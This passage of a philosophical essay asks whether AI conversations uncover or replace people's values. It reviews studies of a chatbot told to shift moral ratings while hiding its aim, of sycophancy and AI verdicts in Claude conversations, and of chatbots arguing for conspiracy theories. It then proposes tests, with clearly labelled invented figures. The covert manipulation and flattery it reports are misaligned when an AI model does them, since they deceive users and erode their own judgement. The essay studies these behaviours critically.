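The result is hard to interpret because the chatbot pushed towards the middle of the scale whenever the first rating was above or below 5. A participant given 13 seconds to judge a father who wants his son to be a pilot may give an extreme rating, then moderate it after thinking about the father's motives. A defender of the uncovering view could say that the conversation corrected a hasty answer, and that the participants' considered judgement was closer to 5 all along. The cats-and-dogs conversations can't rule this out, since they gave people nothing to reconsider. They show only that ratings don't change over five minutes when nobody discusses the act.

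Extreme ratings also tend to drift towards the average when people repeat them, even if nothing has happened in between. To check for this, Teng and colleagues separated the undiscussed scenes with high first ratings from those with low ones. Neither group moved during the five minutes, so drift doesn't explain the immediate effect. By the two-week follow-up, the undiscussed scenes with high first ratings had also become more acceptable, while the ratings that the chatbot had lowered stayed where they were. Teng and colleagues take this as proof that the persuasion lasted, but the gap between the two sets of ratings had narrowed, so the check doesn't establish how much of the chatbot's effect was left. The evidence for a lasting change is better for the stricter view, where the change was much larger, though it comes from only 26 people.

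The paper's title refers to moral values, but participants rated particular acts. In the terms of reflective equilibrium, the chatbot changed their judgements about cases, and a person could change several such judgements without giving up any principle. For instance, someone who becomes less critical of the teacher may still care just as much about children but have decided that the pupil wasn't really hurt. Participants' ratings of how much punishment people deserved hardly moved in the chatbot's direction, which also suggests that their principles may not have changed. Changed judgements about cases still matter to someone who later uses them to test a principle, as Mara used her refusal of the senior title.

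The effect lasted two weeks in the Hong Kong study, but the shift in value priorities that Rahman and colleagues found faded within minutes. One likely reason for the difference is that the Hong Kong participants rated the same eight scenes again and could remember the arguments about them. Rahman and colleagues ended with a new dilemma and new questions, so what participants had learned about the previous dilemma was little help.

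Teng and colleagues conclude that participants didn't notice the attempt to influence them, based on ratings of how likeable and convincing each chatbot was, which didn't differ significantly between the two. These ratings don't establish what participants noticed. People can like someone they know is trying to change their mind, and it is unclear what it would mean for a conversation about cats to be convincing. Participants did like the chatbot whose prompt required it to conceal its aim about as much as the companion chatbot that wasn't trying to influence them.

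By most of the accounts of manipulation discussed earlier, this chatbot was manipulative, even though it worked by asking relevant questions. Its prompt is close to a set of instructions for asking the selective questions in Mara's case. Someone who read only the conversation might have taken the chatbot for a thoughtful coach helping a person reflect.

### What people ask for in ordinary conversations

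Outside experiments, the influence often starts with the user. Sharma and colleagues analysed about 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. They looked for *value judgement distortion*, in which an AI moves someone's sense of what is good, right or important away from that person's own values. Because they could rarely tell from a transcript what those values were, they assessed the *potential* for distortion instead. Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed conversations where distortion was very unlikely, such as requests for help with code. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the potential in the remaining conversations, roughly 110,000, as none, mild, moderate or severe.

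In a mild case of potential value distortion, the user occasionally asks for the AI's opinion on a question of value but keeps the final say. In a severe case, the user hands over moral judgement altogether, for example by asking forty times whether they are a good person. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, estimates that roughly 1 in 2,100 conversations are severe cases, 1 in 210 are moderate and 1 in 70 are mild. The risk was highest in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 8% of which had moderate or severe potential to distort the user's values, beliefs or actions, compared with under 1% for software development.

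In a typical severe case, someone describes a partner's behaviour over dozens of messages and asks "am I wrong?", and Claude calls the partner toxic or manipulative and advises leaving. The users nearly always asked for the verdict and rarely disputed it. This is closer to what Rogers saw in people who had come to rely on others' judgement than to what happened to Mara, whose AI asked questions and proposed a wording. One of the invented examples in the coding rules resembles Rogers's story of the boy who wanted to be an artist. A user wants to study art, their parents want engineering, and the AI replies that the parents are right. The rules count this as moderate even if it happens only once, because the AI is so confident and the decision matters so much.

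The rates have the usual problems of automated coding. Claude Opus 4.5 gave exactly the same rating as a human labeller in 74% of 350 test ratings and came within one level in 96%, a generous standard on a four-level scale. This agreement shows that the model applied the rules much as a person would, but it isn't evidence that the rules identify conversations that lead people away from their values.

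### People who said "it wasn't me"

In about 50 conversations, users said they regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted or coached them to write, mostly to romantic interests, former partners or relatives. They said things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". These cases are the closest in the data to people recognising that they had acted against their own values.

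Sharma and colleagues class them as distorted *actions*, however. In the main sample, they found no case in which a user recognised that the AI had distorted a value judgement. They warn against reading much into this, since people who regret a judgement may never return to say so, and people who have lost touch with their values may not know it. Both points are reasonable, but they also mean we don't know how often values are actually distorted. The rate could be close to zero or much higher than the rate for actions.

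The regret is also hard to interpret, because the messages often led to rejection, blocking or a worse quarrel. If an ex-partner had replied warmly, the same user might have felt that Claude had helped them say what they meant. People tend to see their true self in whatever they think is good, and they may be just as quick to disown what turned out badly. "It wasn't me" is therefore open to the same doubt as "I always did". The claim is better evidence when the person felt uneasy before sending the message, as those who mentioned their intuition may have.

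### Whether a transcript can show the difference

The coding rules are meant to separate distortion from legitimate help. They exempt an AI that clarifies someone's existing values through questions, offers several perspectives or supports "genuine exploration with integration". In one example, a user asks what a good person does when a friend is in an abusive relationship. The AI asks what worries the user most, and the user weighs being judgemental against being supportive, then reaches their own conclusion. The rules rate the distortion in this conversation as "none".

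That rating seems right for the example, but it relies on signs that a steered conversation can also contain. Suppose someone applied the rules to the three ways the craft version of Mara's session could have gone. The open session would correctly be rated "none". The covert session would probably get the same rating, because the chatbot asked questions, claimed to have no view and let her draw the conclusion. The transcript wouldn't show that her manager had ordered the result or that the chatbot had held back the cases on the other side.

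The flattery session would probably pass as well, because an AI that mainly approves of value judgements the user has already expressed doesn't count as distorting them. The reason given is that the user is expressing their own values, but whether those values are their own is the question in dispute. When Mara says at the start that advancement matters most, she may only be repeating what her parents rewarded, and an AI that applauds her would still be rated "none" for distortion.

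The rules work better when the AI issues verdicts. If Mara had asked what her values should be and accepted the answer without discussion, the transcript would show that she had handed over the judgement. It wouldn't show whether the answer was wrong for her, since the verdict might have matched everything she had cared about for years. To find that out, someone would have to know what she valued beforehand.

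In an example from Anthropic's summary that is close to Mara's case, someone deciding whether to leave a job talks to Claude and begins to give more weight to titles and pay than to "values they actually hold, such as creative fulfillment". Like the earlier forest example, this one specifies the person's values in advance. If Mara had always wanted to advance and had been hiding it out of fear, an AI that persuaded her to choose craft would be distorting her judgement.

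Sharma and colleagues' figures therefore measure how often people let an AI decide questions of value for them, but not how often people end up with values that aren't theirs.

### Sycophancy and what users reward

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a larger share of thumbs up than average. People who choose to rate a conversation may be unusual, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful reply. Still, if being given a moral verdict bothered them, there would probably be some sign of it in the ratings.

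Conversations in which users appeared to have acted on distorted values, or sent messages they disowned, got lower ratings than average. This is less informative than it sounds, because the researchers used expressions of regret to help identify these cases, and people who regret a conversation are unlikely to rate it highly. The researchers also could not find a clear example of a distorted value judgement to check that part of their method against.

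These ratings matter because training on human feedback can encourage sycophancy. Developers often build a *preference model*, which predicts the reply people would prefer, and reward the chatbot for replies that score well. To test whether this also encourages an AI to take over people's judgement, Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts that invited it to do so, generated 32 replies to each, and used a preference model to select the best reply from increasingly large sets. If the model favoured replies that took over the user's judgement, their share among the selected replies should have risen as the sets grew. It hardly changed. Training with that model would therefore do little to encourage or correct the problem.

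According to Anthropic, sycophancy has declined across generations of its models but has not disappeared. It also argues that reducing sycophancy further won't be enough, because users often ask Claude for a verdict and it gives one. That may be right, although Anthropic benefits from an explanation that makes users partly responsible. Developers could train a chatbot to decline to answer, as a friend can when asked "am I wrong?" for the twentieth time.

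Sycophancy is a poor explanation for the shift towards personal focus. Every participant in that experiment opened with the same neutral message, which gave the AI no opinion to agree with. An AI that agreed with everyone should also have moved people towards whatever they already favoured. The Hong Kong chatbot argued against people's first answer, and they liked it no less than the one that chatted about pets. So a chatbot may be able to challenge someone without losing their goodwill, even when the challenge is dishonest.

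### From influence to authenticity

These findings support a premise of the replacement view, that a short conversation with an AI can change how people rank their values or judge an action. The evidence is good for changes measured within minutes but weaker for lasting ones. It also suggests that people's satisfaction with a conversation is a poor guide to how much it influenced them.

But evidence that an AI changed a person's values doesn't show that the new value is foreign to them. Researchers would also need independent evidence of what the person valued, and none of these studies provides it. Rahman and colleagues had each participant's answers to 19 questions from a few minutes earlier. When the answers changed, either set might have been closer to what the person cared about. The same is true of a moral rating made in 13 seconds. Yun and colleagues had no third measure to determine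 whether a participant's questionnaire or the AI's chart was right.

Applying the theories of ownership would also require information that nobody collected. Christman's test, for example, depends on how a person reacts when she learns how she came by a value. At the end of their experiment, Rahman and colleagues told participants that the study was about shifts in values and let them withdraw their data. They could also have asked participants whose priorities had moved whether they stood by the new ones or wanted the old ones back. The session ended there, so it is unknown whether people would have felt misled, grateful or indifferent.

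## Tests that could tell discovery from replacement

None of those studies could compare a person's new values with independent evidence of that person's earlier values. Six tests could supply some of that evidence. The table applies them to the craft version of Mara's story.

| Test | Uncovering view predicts | Replacement view predicts | Articulation view predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does putting craft first explain what she did before the session? | Yes, better than ambition does | No better than other rankings an AI might have suggested | It explains part of it but leaves the ranking open |
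| Do questioners who argue opposite sides lead her to the same place? | Yes | No, she goes where each one pushes | Only where her past is clear |
| Do other models and human questioners lead her there too? | Yes | Only if they share a leaning | They agree on what matters to her but not on the order |
| Does the ranking last without the AI? | Yes | Only while something keeps rewarding it | Yes, if she starts living by it |
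| Does it survive her learning how the AI steered her? | Yes | It weakens | She may keep the ranking but should drop "always did" |
| Does it guide choices that cost her something? | Yes, even in situations the session never touched | Mainly where other people approve | Increasingly, as she practises it |

### What she did before the session

The two refusals fit several values, so Mara needs a fuller record, such as old messages, how she spent her free time and what she sacrificed for other things. But she may reinterpret this record to fit her new ranking. For example, she could see an evening spent redoing a colleague's report as love of craft if she now ranks craft first, or as an attempt to impress her manager if she ranks advancement first. Her own sense of which interpretation fits is a poor check, as the choice-blindness experiment by Hall and colleagues showed.

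A better method is to give the record to people who know nothing about the session and ask them which value came first. If most of them choose craft, that supports the uncovering view. They should see everything from a fixed period, because Mara could otherwise hand over only the messages that suit her.

### Opposed questioners

Questioners with opposing aims can move similar people's beliefs far apart. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned them a chatbot that argued for or against it. In the first of four experiments, average belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it.

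If Mara talked to a chatbot that argued for advancement and still put craft first, the replacement view would look less likely. But she might only be sticking to her first answer. In *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) asked 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with other graduate degrees to rate trolley cases from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). The average rating for switching the trolley so that it killed one person instead of five was 3.2 when people saw that case first, and 4.2 when they had already judged a case of killing someone more directly. Asking people to reflect didn't reduce the effect.

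Ratings of pushing a man in front of the trolley moved much less, from 5.5 when that case came first to 5.2 when it came second. *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* reports a similar asymmetry. Participants generally accepted an application in a case about MS when they saw that case first, but tended to refuse it when they had already seen a case about depression. Their answers on the depression case hardly changed with the order. So order affects some judgements much more than others. Mara's refusal of shameful work may be stable even if her ranking of craft and advancement depends on who speaks first.

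The evidence is weaker for general principles, which are closer to values. *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) found that the order of cases also influenced which principles philosophers accepted. One was the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harming someone as a means is worse than harming them as a side effect. A blog post about that study, *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012), reports that 62% accepted the doctrine when they saw the switch case first and 46% when they saw the push case first. In the 2015 experiment the figures were 59% and 62%, so the effect did not recur. *Let's not get ahead of ourselves* (Rehren and Blunden, 2024) adds that the 2012 effect on judgements of the switch case was only about half a point on the seven-point scale, and that people may have been updating their beliefs in response to new evidence.

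### Other models and human questioners

Mara could repeat the session with chatbots from other companies, but they might agree because of shared training. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often agree even when both are wrong, and that this happens more often with more accurate models. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made forecasts on 568 questions with known outcomes, and their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82.

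Models may be even more alike when a decision involves values. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) gave ten models 3,000 dilemmas, and the values behind their decisions correlated at 0.99 or more for every pair. The 47 human participants varied far more, although their average closely matched the models'. If the same values shape how models question people, all ten might draw Mara towards an average person's priorities. They might also overlook less common values. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025), ten values made up 81.6% of those models mentioned when explaining moral judgements, while people's ten most common values made up 35.2% of theirs.

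Researchers disagree about how far this sameness extends to open-ended answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 50 metaphors about time from each of 25 models, and most described time as a river or, less often, a weaver. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) objects that the earlier paper compared answers to the same question with answers to different questions. That test was too easy, it argues, because any two answers to the same question will have a good deal in common.

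Disagreement between models can mislead too, because a single model's answers may vary. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) presented models with the same trade-offs in reverse order, and in 26 of 30 sets the models ranked the principles differently or stopped ranking them consistently. Mara should therefore run each model twice before comparing it with another. She should also compare the reasons each model draws out of her, since *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) found that models can reach the same moral verdicts as people for different reasons. One model might lead her toward craft because she loves the work, and another because she dislikes managing people.

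Agreement with human questioners would be better evidence, though not fully independent, because models learned from human writing. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six models, most about policy proposals and the rest about travel. The models' effects on opinion didn't differ significantly overall. Average opinions tended to move the same way as in earlier deliberative polls, where citizens read balanced materials and discussed them in small groups. But the polls had brought people's opinions closer together, while the AI conversations left them slightly further apart. People can also change their opinions on the policies discussed, such as taxes and energy, without reordering their values.

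### Time, disclosure and cost

A ranking that lasts a year without further sessions is more than a passing mood, but it may only reflect strong conditioning, as Mara's ambition may have. A single later measurement can also mislead. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* found that people who changed a moral judgement between two surveys were more likely than others to change it again by a third, and that few of the changes seemed to come from new reasons. Researchers therefore need to measure the ranking several times both before and after the session.

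To test whether Mara's ranking survives disclosure, someone would show her the AI's instructions and the cases it left out. But disclosure often comes with a counterargument. After the chatbot had argued for a conspiracy theory, Costello and colleagues told participants that it had misled them, and another chatbot rebutted its false claims. Average belief fell to 5.8 points below its starting level, but it is unclear how much of the fall came from learning about the deception and how much from the rebuttal. Mara should therefore learn how the AI steered her before she hears any new case for advancement.

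Rereading the AI's reasons may not help her much either. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) found that advice on whether to sacrifice one person to save five influenced people even when it came without an argument. So Mara could find the AI's reasons sound even though they weren't what persuaded her.

For the last test, suppose her employer offers a third promotion with a large pay rise, and she refuses. This is stronger evidence than a questionnaire answer because she gives something up. But if she has told all her friends that craft is her true calling, she may refuse because accepting would embarrass her. A sacrifice that nobody else knows about, in a situation the AI never mentioned, would be stronger evidence.

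### Mara's odds, with invented numbers

Suppose we start out thinking it equally likely that Mara already put craft first before the session (uncovering) or that the session alone made her do so (replacement). She then gets three results. The probabilities below are invented.

| Invented result | Probability if uncovering is true | Probability if replacement is true | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
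| People who don't know about the session read her old messages and choose craft | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 |
| A second company's chatbot also leads her to craft | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 |
| A third company's chatbot does the same | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 |

If the results are independent once we assume either claim, we can multiply:

odds of uncovering against replacement = 1 × 2 × 4 × 4 = 32

That is a probability of 32/33, or about 97%.

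Now suppose that the second and third chatbots share a leaning towards craft because of similar training. If replacement is true and the second has already led her to craft, the third probably will too, so the probability of the last result rises from 0.2 to 0.8. Its ratio falls to 0.8 ÷ 0.8 = 1:

odds = 1 × 2 × 4 × 1 = 8

The probability of uncovering is now about 89%, and the chance that this conclusion is wrong has risen from 1 in 33 to 1 in 9. If the AI in her original session had the same leaning, the second chatbot's agreement was also to be expected, so its ratio falls to 1 too. That leaves odds of 2 to 1, or about 67%. All the remaining support comes from the old messages, and adding more chatbots with the same leaning wouldn't increase it.

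The calculation also leaves out the articulation view. Suppose that view starts out as probable as each of the other two and predicts all three results as well as uncovering does. Even if the results are independent, the weights are then 32 for uncovering, 32 for articulation and 1 for replacement. Replacement becomes unlikely, but the probability of uncovering is only about 49%, because the results don't distinguish uncovering from articulation.

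### An experiment

Mara can hear the two questioners for the first time in only one order. Researchers could address this by recruiting several hundred people who, like her, are torn between craft and advancement. Participants would rank the two values three times over six weeks and share their messages from the previous year. Independent raters would use the messages to predict which value each person would put first after careful reflection.

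The researchers would then randomly assign participants to three groups. One talks to an AI that argues for craft and, two weeks later, to one that argues for advancement. Another has the same conversations in the opposite order. The third reflects in writing, without AI, for the same amount of time on both occasions. This group is necessary because reflection alone can have an effect. *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* reports that it affected judgements about moral dilemmas.

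Both AIs should be the same model, equally warm, and limited to accurate claims so that neither side can win by inventing evidence. When Costello and colleagues told their chatbot to use only accurate arguments, its ability to promote conspiracy theories fell by about two-thirds, while its ability to debunk them hardly changed. Participants would consent beforehand to talking with an AI that argues for one side without saying which. Six months later they would rank the values again, both before and after learning how the AI had steered them. The researchers would also record any real decisions about promotion.

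The results in the next two tables are invented. Each percentage is the share of a group that puts craft first, except in the last column, which shows how often the ranking at six months matches the raters' prediction. Random guesses would match about half the time.

**Invented results that favour the uncovering view**

| Group | Before | After first session | After second session | Six months later | Matches prediction |
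|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Craft argued first | 40% | 62% | 60% | 61% | 82% |
| Advancement argued first | 40% | 58% | 61% | 60% | 80% |
| Reflection alone | 40% | 52% | 57% | 59% | 79% |

**Invented results that favour the replacement view**

| Group | Before | After first session | After second session | Six months later | Matches prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Craft argued first | 40% | 66% | 25% | 29% | 55% |
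| Advancement argued first | 40% | 19% | 63% | 58% | 50% |
| Reflection alone | 40% | 41% | 40% | 40% | 78% |

In the uncovering results, the side the AI took makes little difference, even after one session. The comparison after the first session is more informative than the one after the second, because by the second both groups have heard both sides and two opposite pushes might have cancelled out. The raters also predict fairly well who will end up where. In the replacement results, people adopt the view of whichever AI they heard last and mostly keep it, and their old messages predict their ranking only if they reflected alone. If every group had instead returned to 40% after six months, the sessions would have changed only people's momentary priorities.

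If the articulation view is right, the results should depend on how clear a person's past was. People whose messages pointed strongly to one value would end up with it whichever AI they talked to first. People with mixed records would tend to adopt the ranking that the first AI helped them put into words, and many would keep it because they had begun to act on it. The raters might then predict correctly for 85% of the people with clear records and about half of those with mixed ones.

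### How near existing studies come

Among the AI experiments, Costello and colleagues come closest to such a test. They randomised the direction of the argument, chose people who were undecided, and later corrected those who had heard the case for a conspiracy, which made the design something like a crossover for that group. But they had no group that reflected alone, and they studied factual beliefs. Such beliefs can be checked, and a fact-check rated 91% of the theories false, but nobody can look up whether Mara should put craft first.

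Teng and colleagues studied moral judgements, but their chatbot normally chose its direction based on the participant's first rating, not at random. Their study had no crossover and no group that reflected alone. Rahman and colleagues measured value priorities directly, but randomly assigned people to different models rather than to opposite sides. In their 2009 experiment, Maio and three co-authors randomised which value students heard promoted, but they didn't use AI or check the students again later. Combining these designs would be expensive, mainly because of the old messages and the long follow-up, but each part is feasible.

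### What the tests leave open

If craft passes all six tests, Mara has good evidence that she put it first before the session, but a teacher might have shamed her into caring about careful work when she was nine. Her ambition could also do well on several of the tests, since it lasted for decades and may have guided many choices that required sacrifice. If craft fails the tests, it is probably new, but it could still be her own by Christman's test if she learns how she came to value it and doesn't feel alienated from it. The six tests give evidence about whether she already held a value and how it arose. To call that value authentic, she also needs a theory of which histories, if any, make a value her own.
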